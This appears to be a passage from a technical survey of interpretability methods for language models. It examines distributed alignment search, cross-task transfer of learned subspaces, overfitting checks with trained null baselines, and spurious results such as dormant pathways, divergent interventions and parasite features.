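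They could not run this control for gender agreement, because there was no suitable replacement for "he" and "she" across the languages. The new labels also leave the rest of the sentence unchanged, so the control is a narrower test than Kumon and Yanaka's.

Neither of the two transfer studies reports a random-subspace floor. CausalGym provides a good substitute for the English one. In the same three Pythia models, it found that a random direction had an average effect of 0.01 to 0.02, compared with 10.83 in the English study. CausalGym averages over layers instead of taking the best one, but this can hardly explain the difference. A single random direction should also do very little in the multilingual study, but this can't be checked from the published scores.

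### Transfer that falls with distance

Transfer was higher between languages with similar grammar. Typological distance measures how much two languages' syntactic features differ. In a regression that controlled for the model and the two languages, increasing this distance by one standard deviation lowered the log-odds effect by 0.32 to 1.04, depending on the construction and position. In terms of odds, this multiplies the effect by 0.73 to 0.35.

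Language family explained less. Transfer within a family was significantly higher than transfer across all languages in 13 of 36 comparisons, none of them for filler-gap dependencies.

Boguraev and colleagues argue that this gradient is evidence against a subspace that merely matches translated words. The evidence is fairly weak, because they also found that typologically similar languages share more tokens and cognates (words with a common origin). A subspace that matched words would probably also transfer better between such languages.

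### One mechanism, overlapping mechanisms or similar ones

Partial transfer is hard to interpret even when the controls are good. Suppose task A uses direction a and task B uses direction b, with an angle θ between them. If the source and base states for B differ only along b, and the model reads the answer along b, then swapping a has cos²θ times the effect of swapping b. At 45°, transfer is 50%, which is far above the 0.05% expected from a random direction in 2,048 dimensions but doesn't show that the model uses one mechanism.

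At least three situations would give the same average of 50%:

- Similar directions: each task has its own direction, and the two are 45° apart.
- Overlapping mechanisms: half the effect on task B comes from A's direction and half from another one that A doesn't use.
- One mechanism, used sometimes: half the items in task B use A's mechanism, and the others use something else.

We can recognise the third from the scores for individual items, which should fall into two groups. The first two are harder to separate because, if both parts of B's mechanism always change together, they add up to a single direction 45° from a, and the geometry is the same in both cases. Distinguishing them requires inputs on which one part changes without the other. A binary property such as singular or plural may have no such inputs, and then "similar" and "overlapping" may describe the same thing.

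This simple model also predicts equal transfer in both directions. In the English study, common constructions tended to transfer to others, while rare ones tended to receive transfer, with some exceptions. The researchers suggest that rare constructions appear too seldom for the language model to develop separate mechanisms for them, so it uses those of common ones.

### When transfer needs a fitted alignment

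*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Gurbir Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides an example where one part of a computation transfers directly and another does not. The prompts give an interval, such as January to March, and a new starting month, such as May, so the correct answer is July.

The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B on every combination of three months, A, B and C. They then split the state at the last token into parts that depend on one month, on two jointly, or on all three. The joint part for the first two months is

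h_AB = E_C[φ] − μ − h_A − h_B

Here φ is the state, E_C averages it over the third month, μ is the overall mean, and h_A and h_B are the parts due to the first and second months individually. This two-way part reflects the interval. Removing it does the most damage around layers 15 to 17. From about layer 18, the model relies on the three-way part, which reflects the answer. The split uses only averages, so there is no training step that could overfit.

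To test transfer, they replaced the two-way part in prompts about months with the corresponding part from prompts about hours. This restored much of the accuracy lost by removing the part. In the Llama models, moving the part from hours to months raised accuracy above the unmodified model's, but moving it from months to hours lowered accuracy. Across seven models and several pairs of domains, two-way parts generally transferred at least partly. Three-way parts transferred between months and hours in the Llama models, but in most other cases replacing them did little better than removing them.

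The three-way parts transferred much better after the researchers used orthogonal Procrustes alignment to fit a rotation from one domain's subspace to the other's. They fitted the rotation on 70% of the prompt wordings and tested it on the rest. As in Juan and colleagues' comparison of text and images, the need for a rotation is evidence against a shared subspace but not against a shared operation.

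The strength of the evidence from the alignment depends on what else a rotation could have matched. The held-out prompts had new names, events and dates, but the same combinations of months as in training. If the twelve answers in each domain were all equally far from one another, a rotation could match them in any order, including one that paired January with seven o'clock. Fitting the same rotation to scrambled pairs would be a good control. If it worked just as well, the successful alignment would not be evidence of a shared cyclic order.

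The two-way part needs a different control. In prompts that only list three months, or ask which month follows the third, the two-way parts can still be arranged by the interval between the months, but they are much smaller, and the three-way structure disappears. A next experiment could take the two-way part from a list prompt, rescale it to the usual size, and transplant it into the interval task. If it restored accuracy as well as the two-way part from the hours task does, then months appearing together would be enough to produce the transfer, and the two tasks would not need to share a computation.

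## Checking whether the learned rotation has overfitted

Unlike a random draw, DAS adjusts its subspace until the swaps produce the predicted answers. With enough freedom, it could fit quirks of its training pairs, or produce the predicted answers even in a model that lacks the hypothesized mechanism.

### How many numbers the search can adjust

A matrix P with k columns of d numbers each has kd entries, but they are not all free. Keeping the columns orthonormal fixes k(k + 1)/2 of them. Turning the columns within the subspace changes P but not PPᵀ, so it has no effect on the swap, and this removes another k(k − 1)/2. The number left is

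kd − k(k + 1)/2 − k(k − 1)/2 = k(d − k)

For a rank-eight subspace in 2,048 dimensions, this is 8 × 2,040 = 16,320. The studies discussed so far differ greatly in how many training pairs they set against this freedom:

| Study | Subspace | Adjustable numbers | Training pairs | Numbers per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalGym (Pythia-1b) | 1 of 2,048 dimensions | 2,047 | 400 | 5 |
| Geiger and colleagues (BERT) | two of 256 each, out of 768 | 196,608 | 24,000 | 8 |
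| Steele and colleagues (Qwen2.5-3B) | 8 of 2,048 | 16,320 | 160 to 240 | 68 to 102 |
| Carry in addition (Olmo-3-7B) | about 2,100 of 4,096 | 4.2 million | 1,024 | 4,100 |

In every row, the search has more parameters than training pairs, which is a reason to check for overfitting. A linear classifier with 2,048 weights could fit almost any labeling of 240 points. A swap is more constrained because it can only use real differences between states and must act through the model's frozen layers, so the parameter count alone isn't evidence that the rotation has overfitted.

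The fair comparison is a trained null baseline. The researcher runs the same search, with the same rank, number of pairs and training steps, in a setting where the claimed mechanism can't exist. For example, the researcher can randomise the model's weights, or keep them and train the subspace to produce answers that no mechanism in the model would give.

### A flexible enough map fits any algorithm

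DAS uses a rotation as its alignment map, the function that re-expresses the network's states before the swap. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation, and any invertible function would do. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. They make five assumptions:

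- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because the map can do all the computing. Each state comes from only one input, so a flexible map can recover the input from the state, compute the value of the algorithm's variable, and store it in one coordinate. The other coordinates encode the input. After a swap, the inverse map only has to send the new combination of coordinates to some state from which the network gives the required output, and the third assumption guarantees that such a state exists.

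Such a map might be impossible to learn from a limited number of examples, so Sutter and colleagues also trained non-linear maps, using reversible neural networks. They first applied these maps to small networks with 16 neurons per layer and the equality task from the original DAS paper. When the small networks had random weights, the most complex maps reached over 80% IIA on held-out data, where guessing would score about 50%.

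They then tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification, where the model names who receives a gift. The algorithm's single variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with random-weight models of all four sizes, although the 31M and 70M models can't do the task even after training. In the 410M model, an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every stage of training, but the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

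Linear maps gave more sensible results. They scored nearly perfectly only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy as it learned. They sometimes exceeded that accuracy, so even with a linear map, part of the score may come from the map rather than the model.

The best test of the two kinds of map used networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to decide whether

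(x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) or (x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆)

A network can compute the two bracketed parts and join them with "or". It can also compute "x₁ = x₂ or x₅ = x₆" and join that to x₃ = x₄ with "and". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use each algorithm. With linear maps, the correct algorithm scored almost perfectly in the layer where they had placed it, while the wrong one scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, the wrong algorithm scored about as well as the correct one.

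Linear maps can therefore distinguish these two algorithms, but 65% to 75% is still a high score for an algorithm that the network doesn't use. An intervention that did nothing would have scored about 50%, because the predicted output changed on half the items.

Restricting the map to rotations avoids the trivial fits but risks missing real mechanisms. For example, some small recurrent networks store sequences in a way that no linear map can separate. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, and recommend judging case by case.

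### Prediction on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and compare it with an argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that any physical system carries out any computation if the definition is loose enough.

Their reply separates implementing an algorithm from being explained by it. They accept that a network implements every algorithm for which a map exists, because a researcher can use the map to control the output. But a good explanation also has to predict what the network will do on inputs that weren't used to find the map. If a researcher uses pictures of faces to find a network's variable for "these two are the same", that variable should also work for arrows pointing up and down.

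A result from Sutter and colleagues supports this standard. In their main experiment with Pythia-410M, the test sentences were new but the names in them also appeared in training, and the results did not separate the trained model, which had learned the task, from the random-weight model, which had not. When they used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the random-weight model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well.

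Geiger and colleagues reply that the maps promised by the theorem proved too hard to learn, even with multi-layer reversible networks. That is true of only one of the three algorithms for the equality task, the one whose variable stores the identity of the first object. Its scores stayed at about 50%. For the other two, the same kind of map reached nearly perfect scores in trained networks, so the difficulty of learning these maps gives little protection against overfitting.

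They also say linear maps are preferable because later parts of a system can easily read information stored in linear form. In 2025 they knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. But they warn that supervised searches such as DAS may find a variable that exists only on the narrow range of inputs used in the search, and that this risk grows as the tools become more powerful.

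### Several algorithms that fit one network

An explanation that predicts well may still not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for the researchers to search through the possible matches between groups of neurons and an algorithm's variables without gradient descent.

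An XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons had 159 matches with a perfect IIA across the two algorithms tested, and each algorithm had at least one. In repeat experiments with other random seeds and network sizes, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. The median number of perfect matches rose from 8 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 3,700 in networks with five.

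These networks are an extreme case. Their two true-or-false inputs have only four combinations, apart from a little noise the researchers added, so perfect agreement is much easier to achieve than on varied text. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently, but argue that someone would have to show why.

The number of matches fell as a network had to learn more logical functions at once, up to about four. This is mildly encouraging for research on many tasks, because learning more functions seems to leave fewer alternative explanations. However, the matches were counted separately for each function, without testing whether one match could serve them all.

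In a transfer test, several subspaces may score equally well on the training task but differently on the others. Whether the tasks appear to share a mechanism could then depend on which subspace the search happened to find.

### Random weights and false labels in BERT

Sheng (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, ran trained nulls on the BERT experiment from Geiger and colleagues' original DAS paper. The hypothesis in that experiment has two variables, one for negation and one for whether the first of two key words entails the second. The original paper included a random-weight check on its small equality network but not on BERT.

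| Condition | IIA |
|---|---|
| Trained BERT, correct variables | 0.952 (best of three; the others were 0.892 and 0.872) |
| Random weights, subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions | 0.360, 0.385, 0.393 |
| Trained BERT, shuffled labels | 0.507 |
| Trained BERT, two random variables | 0.503 |

For the shuffled labels, Sheng kept the same input pairs and randomly permuted the answers the swaps were supposed to produce. For the random variables, Sheng assigned each example two arbitrary true-or-false values and computed the predicted answers from them. DAS did no better than chance in either case.

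These two scores are weak evidence against overfitting, because no method can predict shuffled labels better than chance on held-out pairs, so even a badly overfitted rotation would score 0.50. Overfitting would show up on the training pairs, so the training loss is better evidence, and it supports Sheng's conclusion. The loss fell to 77 with the correct variables but remained at 680 with shuffled labels and about 2,370 with random variables, which means the rotation could not memorise the false answers.

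That conclusion may not carry over to smaller experiments. Sheng used 24,000 training examples, with about eight adjustable numbers per example. Steele and colleagues had 68 to 102 per example, which makes memorising much easier. Sheng also trained for only five passes through the data, or about 1,900 steps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on a random-weight Pythia-31M, the loss stayed flat until about step 6,000, then dropped suddenly. Anyone who stopped that run before the drop would have concluded that the random model couldn't be aligned.

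Sheng notes that the wrong hypotheses in these tests were obviously wrong, and that a plausible one would be a harder test. The original paper includes a rival hypothesis that comes close to this, with a single variable that stores the identity of a key word and no variable for negation or entailment. At the same layer, it scored up to 0.96 on the training data, compared with 1.00 for the favoured hypothesis. DAS easily rejects random variables, but it separated these two serious candidates by as little as 0.04, which is only a small margin.

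### When a random network is too easy to beat

The scores for random-weight BERT are well below 0.50, which is odd for a choice between two answers. Sheng takes this to mean that the rotation clearly passed the overfitting check, but it could also mean that the network gave nearly the same answer whatever the input.

Sheng's other figures support this. The random network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.333 on the task itself. A model that always gives the same answer gets this score when F1 is averaged across two equally common labels. If Sheng's code also computes the intervention score as an average F1, scores of 0.33 to 0.39 would mean the swaps hardly ever changed the output.

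A network whose output doesn't vary is a poor null, because no rotation could score well in it, however prone to overfitting the method was. Whole-state patching is a quick way to check for this. If replacing the entire state never changes the answer, replacing part of it probably won't either, and a low score is only weak evidence about whether DAS overfits.

A partly randomised network is more demanding. Sheng also randomised BERT from the top down, one layer at a time, and retrained the rotation at each step:

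| Parts with random weights | Task F1 | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| Output classifier | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| Classifier and layer 11 | 0.333 | 0.682 |
| Classifier and layers 10 and 11 | 0.333 | 0.699 |
| Classifier and layers 9 to 11 | 0.333 | 0.551 |
| Everything | 0.333 | 0.339 |

The swap happens at layer 9. In the fourth row, the layers up to layer 9 are still trained and everything after it is random. The network can no longer do the task and probably gives a constant answer on ordinary inputs. DAS still found a rotation that produced the predicted answer about 70% of the time.

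The likely reason is that the trained lower layers still represent negation and entailment, and the search found directions along which the random upper layers happened to respond. The lower layers contained the information, but the search largely created the link between it and the answer. CausalGym found something similar when a single learned direction shifted the odds between "dog" and "give" according to gender. Since a transfer claim is about how the model uses information, 0.70 seems a fairer floor here than 0.39. Using 0.70 reduces the trained model's lead from 0.56 to 0.25.

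The result of the random-network test in the original DAS paper also depends on how many hidden dimensions the rotation can exploit. Geiger and colleagues froze random networks with a 16-number input and varied the width of the hidden layers. In narrow networks, DAS did no better than the 50% expected by chance. The score rose in much wider networks, and Sheng puts it at 64% when the hidden layer had 4,096 numbers, 256 times the width of the input.

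Geiger and colleagues conclude that DAS can't build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. The increase is modest, which supports their conclusion, but the trend is a concern because many current language models have states of 4,096 numbers or more. Passing the check at BERT's width of 768 doesn't guarantee passing it at that size, so the random network should have the same architecture as the model the claim is about.

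### A subspace that failed on new problems

The carry study, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, gave the search far more freedom than any of the other studies did. It compared a version of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct that had only had supervised fine-tuning with the finished model.

Each pair of addition problems differed in the carry entering one column and was designed so that swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. The study tried four layers and two positions, compared three random seeds on 256 tuning pairs, and fixed the best choice before testing it on 64 new pairs.

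| | Fine-tuned version | Finished version |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions in the subspace (of 4,096) | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| Exact predicted answer, tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Exact predicted answer, new pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Target digit changed, new pairs | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits preserved, new pairs | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The study doesn't give the score on the 1,024 training pairs, so we can't tell whether overfitting explains why the learned rotation, with 4.2 million adjustable parameters, had almost no success on new problems. A high training score would point to overfitting, while a low one would mean that the search never found a working subspace.

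There is some evidence for the second explanation. The study also replaced the whole state at the eight tokens just before the calculation, which involves no learned subspace and so can't overfit. Even at the best layer tried, this never produced the complete predicted answer on 64 further pairs. Those swaps were at a later layer than the learned ones, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the model may not keep the carry in any one place from which a swap could move it. The study leaves open whether the carry is spread over more positions, stored non-linearly, or missed by the training.

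Either way, the held-out test prevented a subspace covering half the state from being mistaken for a carry mechanism. Reporting the training score alongside the held-out score would have taken no extra work and would have shown what went wrong.

### Does transfer rule out overfitting?

One could argue that a transfer test already guards against overfitting. If a subspace fits only quirks of the items in task A, it should do no better than a random subspace on task B, where those quirks are absent. Transfer would then be a stricter held-out test.

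Steele and colleagues found transfer between mental spaces that was far above their random floor. This is a good argument against memorisation, because purely memorising about 200 items would hardly produce such transfer.

Transfer to a second task is a much weaker check against overfitting to anything the two tasks have in common. The clearest example is the random-weight Pythia model, whose map worked perfectly on new sentences because the names were familiar, and failed when they weren't. If a second task had used the same names, the map could easily have appeared to transfer, even though the model had no mechanism to share. That map was non-linear, used half of the state's dimensions and was trained on a million interventions, so a rank-eight rotation is much less likely to produce the same false result. But linear subspaces can have the same weakness, as Thavarasa and Sukumar found with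 new answer words, and Kumon and Yanaka with a new template and vocabulary. Transfer between the mental spaces is therefore good evidence that the subspace isn't fitted to individual items, but it does little to rule out fitting to the colours the spaces share.

Overfitting can also make transfer look worse than it should. A learned subspace may combine a direction that both tasks use with others that help only on the training items. It would then score well on task A and poorly on task B even if the tasks shared a mechanism. Kumon and Yanaka's results may be an example, since patching whole components still worked on the sentences where the learned directions failed. When transfer fails, it is worth repeating the test with a lower rank or more training pairs before concluding that the tasks use separate mechanisms.

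### Splits and trained nulls to run

A single random train-test split catches only the simplest kind of overfitting. Changing one thing at a time between training and test is better, because if the subspace fails when everything changes at once, we can't tell which change mattered.

| What is new in the test set | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Combinations of familiar words | The search memorised particular pairs |
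| Names or objects | The subspace depends on words seen in training |
| Sentence template | The subspace depends on the wording or on a token's position |
| Answer words | The subspace pushes towards particular outputs |
| Task, with all of the above also new | The tasks share only their materials |

The model has to be able to do the task on each new set. Otherwise, the score may be low because the model can't do the task, rather than because the subspace fails to generalize.

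Each trained null should have the same rank, number of pairs and choice of layers as the real search, and should run at least until the training loss has clearly levelled off. Four are worth running:

1. **Shuffled labels.** Permute the predicted answers and retrain, then score the result on its own training pairs. If the search fits shuffled answers nearly as well as real ones, it has enough freedom to memorise the training set.
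2. **A consistent false rule.** Train the subspace to produce answers that follow a rule the model has no reason to use. In the colour tasks, the target could always be the next colour in the order blue, green, red, brown. Because the rule is consistent, a score on held-out items is meaningful, which it isn't for shuffled labels.
3. **Random upper layers.** Keep the trained weights up to the place where the swap happens and randomise everything after it. This shows how well the search can do when the information is present but the model has no learned way of using it.
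4. **Random weights throughout.** Use the same architecture, and check with whole-state patching that the output can change at all.

A transfer study should also test the null subspaces on every pair of training and test tasks. If a subspace trained on the false colour rule for paintings also gave the "next" colour for beliefs, dreams and past times, that transfer would have to come from the colours and sentences the tasks share, because the model has no mechanism for the rule.

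The best of these nulls can replace the random subspace as the floor in the transfer index. If a trained null reached a hypothetical 0.55 on the mental-space tasks, Qwen's index would fall from 0.73 to 0.62 (0.28/0.45).

Trained nulls take longer to produce than random draws but are still practical. Geiger and colleagues needed 1,105 seconds to train one BERT rotation on a consumer graphics card from 2018. At that speed, training nineteen nulls, the fewest that allow a p-value of 0.05, would take about six hours.

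## Checking whether the model itself uses the subspace

A learned subspace can work on new names, sentences and templates and still play no part in how the model normally produces its answer. This happens when the search combines a direction that carries information about the input with one that affects the output, even though the model doesn't connect the two.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose a model's state has only two numbers. The first encodes the subject's gender, −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". The second sets the verb, which is "is" when the number is negative and "are" when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so the second number is −0.2 for both. The first number doesn't affect the verb.

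A researcher tests the false hypothesis that gender controls the verb, so that "is" follows "the man" and "are" follows "the woman". The base state is (−1, −0.2), the source state is (1, −0.2), and the difference is (2, 0).

| What the researcher swaps | Resulting state | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| The first number | (1, −0.2) | is |
| The second number | (−1, −0.2) | is |
| The direction at 45° between them | (0, 0.8) | are |
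| The whole state | (1, −0.2) | is |

The 45° direction is about (0.71, 0.71). The difference has a component of 1.41 along it, so the swap adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1) to the base. The difference in gender therefore pushes the second number above zero, something it never does in the model itself. The angle doesn't have to be exact, since any direction between about 6° and 84° would flip the verb.

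Swapping the other way, from "the man" into "the woman", gives (0, −1.2) and the verb "is", again as the false hypothesis predicts. New nouns would give the same results because the model encodes their gender too, so testing on held-out data can't expose the problem. Copying the whole state exposes it here, but only because the source and base differ in nothing else that affects the answer.

### Dormant pathways

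Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described an extreme form of this problem, in which the swapped direction is a mixture of two others. One is disconnected, meaning that it varies between inputs but can't affect the output, and the other is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but hardly varies. Swapping along the mixture uses the variation in the disconnected direction to activate the dormant one.

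Their toy network takes a number x, turns it into the hidden state (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping in the source's third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping in the source's component along the 45° direction between the first two numbers gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 5.

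Swapping everything except that 45° direction gives (3, −2, 5) and leaves the output at 1. The direction would therefore pass the check that Chen and colleagues applied to SELECT and LOAD, where swapping the subspace changed the answer and swapping everything else did not. That check can detect a simple duplicate elsewhere in the state but can miss a dormant pathway.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for dormant pathways in GPT-2 Small, using the task of naming who receives a gift. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and name mover heads in later layers read the signal. The researchers used DAS to find one direction for this signal in the residual stream after layer 8 and another in the 3,072 hidden values of the layer 8 MLP. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

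The MLP's hidden values affect the rest of the model only through a matrix that reduces them to 768 numbers. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions are therefore in the matrix's null space, where changes have no effect. The researchers removed the part of the learned direction that lay in the null space and repeated the swap:

| What the researchers swapped | Preference for the right name removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
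|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's hidden values | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the main name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A value above 100% means that the average preference reversed. Removing the part of the MLP direction that can't affect the output by itself eliminated most of that direction's effect, while the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. Both directions had been tested on new names, objects and places, and on a new template. A larger subspace had the same problem. A 100-dimensional subspace in the MLP had an effect of 62%, which fell to 17% when the researchers separated the null-space parts from the rest.

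The most convincing evidence comes from an MLP with random weights. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in it, then took the change produced by the swap and added it to the real MLP's output. The effect was even larger than with the real MLP's direction. Since random weights contain no learned mechanism, the direction seems to work because the MLP sits between the heads that write the signal and those that read it. They expect most MLPs in such positions to contain a similar direction and recommend searching the residual stream instead.

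### Are these directions illusions?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a model's states naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction may lie partly in the null space. Their example is the third number in the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as genuine. Removing its null-space part leaves only 20% of the effect, so the output moves from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5.

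Removing the null-space part shortens the direction, and the 20% figure comes from using the shortened vector without rescaling it. A subspace swap normally uses a direction of length one, and after rescaling to that length the output is 5 again. By Wu and colleagues' own definition, rescaling removes the loss, although they write that it would make the loss larger. Rescaling also restores the dormant direction's full effect, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The toy network is therefore too simple to show whether the null-space test works.

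Wu and colleagues also regard a direction that changes only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several heads share this job, so one component can matter without changing the answer by itself. In another experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues rightly object that such a direction may only return the source's answer.

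The reply shows that overlap with the null space doesn't prove a direction spurious. Explaining why random weights worked so well, or why swapping all the MLP's hidden values did nothing useful, is much harder. These results are a serious problem for a claim about the model's own mechanism, whether or not one calls them illusions. The two sides may also be closer than the titles suggest, since Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the published version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

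### States that the model never produces

A dormant pathway is one example of a more general problem, in which an intervention creates a state outside the range that the model produces naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call this divergence in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a model's natural states fill a circle of radius 1. An intervention that takes the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) creates (1, 1), which is outside the circle. The researchers prove that this can happen for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three common methods, including Boundless DAS, and found divergence in all three.

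Divergence is often harmless. If a variable affects the output only through its sign, replacing 3 with 1 may create a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same. This doesn't undermine the claim that a direction controls the output, but it could mislead someone studying the steps in between.

Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway or causes a dormant change in behaviour. They illustrate hidden pathways with a small network that sorts states into classes A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to two class-B states moved both into class A, so both interventions count as successes. But one of them worked only by activating a unit that is silent for every natural state of either class.

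A dormant change in behaviour appears only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the altered state gave class A until a separate context input reached 0.75, and then gave class C. Natural states never give class C while that input is below 1. This is a particular concern for transfer tests, because a second task is a new context, and a swap that looks harmless on the training task could have a different effect there.

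One remedy is to penalise divergence while training the subspace. The researchers averaged natural states with the values a successful swap should produce, then penalised the distance between the swapped state and that average. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. In small synthetic networks, a version of this penalty used on its own gave a divergence of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS training, and kept IIA above 99%. It also improved transfer to a held-out group of classes. But Grant and colleagues warn that a swapped state can be close to natural ones and still activate a hidden pathway.

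### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a subspace can be spurious even if it contains no disconnected or dormant direction. In the two-number example, the model might use the first number to choose between "he" and "she" and the second for number agreement. Both directions would then be active in normal use, and only the link between them would be false.

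Their definition has three parts:

- A discriminative direction separates the inputs that have some property from those that don't, with a clear gap between the two groups.
- A steering direction controls an output. Pushing the state far enough one way gives one answer, and pushing it far enough the other way gives the other.
- A parasite feature is a match between a model and an algorithm that uses a discriminative direction to move the state along a steering direction, although the two are causally independent in the model.

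The paper doesn't strictly define "causally independent", but it gives two conditions, either of which should usually be enough: the two concepts are unrelated in the training data, or moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect the threshold on the steering direction. Identifying a parasite feature therefore requires some judgement, which is easy for gender and verb number but harder for a variable the model might plausibly use.

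The main theorem is that a linear map can make the false algorithm match the model if both directions exist, they don't lie along the same line (they can be at right angles), and the two groups are far enough apart compared with the spread inside each. The last condition is needed because a swap between groups must push every state across the threshold, and a swap within a group must push none across.

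The proof also assumes that the model already gives the algorithm's answers when there is no swap. This assumption is reasonable for addition but not for the gender rule, because the model continues "the woman" with "is". A swap between two feminine subjects would have to produce "are" to match the rule, but in the experiment the researchers trained same-gender swaps to leave the odds unchanged.

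### Which results need more than a rotation

Most DAS studies use rotations, so it matters whether a rotation alone can create a parasite feature. With a rank-one rotation, the swap reads the difference between two states along one direction and writes it back along the same direction. If the directions for gender and verb number are at right angles, the swap can transfer at most half of the gender difference to verb number. A general linear map can read along one direction, write along another, and amplify the result.

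Suppose the second number in the earlier example were −1.5 instead of −0.2. The 45° swap would give (0, −0.5), and the verb would still be "is". A linear map could use the gender difference of 2 to add 2 × (1, 1), giving (1, 0.5) and the verb "are". Sutter and colleagues prove a second theorem for rotations under stricter conditions. Each group's distance from the midpoint must exceed the largest natural value along the steering direction plus the threshold, and the states within each group must not vary too much.

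The experiments compared ordinary rank-one rotations with a slightly richer map, which rotates the state, applies a linear map to the first two coordinates, and swaps only the first. The gender rule experiment used 400 pairs for training and 50 others for testing. The experiment on the carry in two-digit addition, where a successful swap changes the answer by 10, used 34,400 training pairs and 1,000 test items.

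| False or doubtful feature | Model | Ordinary rotation | Slightly richer map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender controls verb number | Pythia-1b | Some effect, but less consistent | Strong effect across layers |
| Gender controls verb number | Qwen2-1.5b | Log-odds effect of 2.03 | 2.83 |
| Gender controls verb number | GPT2-Medium | Log-odds effect of 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Carry controls the tens digit | Llama-3.1-8B | Doesn't align reliably | At least 96.6% accuracy |
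| Topic controls sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | Not given | Log-odds effect of 3.6 |

The log-odds figures are for the best layer tested. The carry result and the strong effect in Pythia-1b need the richer map, but in GPT2-Medium an ordinary rotation did just as well, multiplying the odds of the predicted verb by about 13 on average. The richer map had a log-odds effect of 4.3 on genuine number agreement in Pythia-1b. Sutter and colleagues leave open why GPT2-Medium differs, but a study can't rule out parasite features simply by using rotations.

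The sentiment result is similarly odd. The model reads sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and judges whether they are positive. The learned swap made the judgement depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment, and it worked with new nouns and adjectives.

### Plotting natural states and removing the subspace

The carry is a plausible variable, unlike the gender rule, which was designed to be false. *MIB* includes it as a benchmark task, and high accuracy on 1,000 new items would normally count as good evidence for it. Sutter and colleagues used three more tests to argue that the feature they found is parasitic.

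They first plotted the plane formed by the two coordinates in the linear part of the map. They moved prompts to points across this plane, recorded how the answer changed, and marked where the natural states fell. For genuine number agreement, singular subjects fall in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region that produces plural ones. For the carry, sums with and without a carry form separate groups, but both groups lie in a central region where the answer doesn't change. The answer goes up or down by 10 only when the state moves at right angles to the line between the groups. Moving a state from one natural group to the other therefore doesn't change the answer, which is hard to reconcile with the model reading the carry from this plane.

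The second test trained the map on amounts other than 10. The map could make the presence of a carry raise or lower the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible method of addition adds 3 because there is a carry, so the success with 10 is poor evidence that the model uses this direction to carry. This test works like the consistent false rule among the trained nulls.

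The third test was ablation, which removes the state's component in the subspace and checks whether the model can still do the task:

| What the researchers removed | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The learned two-dimensional subspace | 98.8% |
| Random two-dimensional subspaces (ten draws) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

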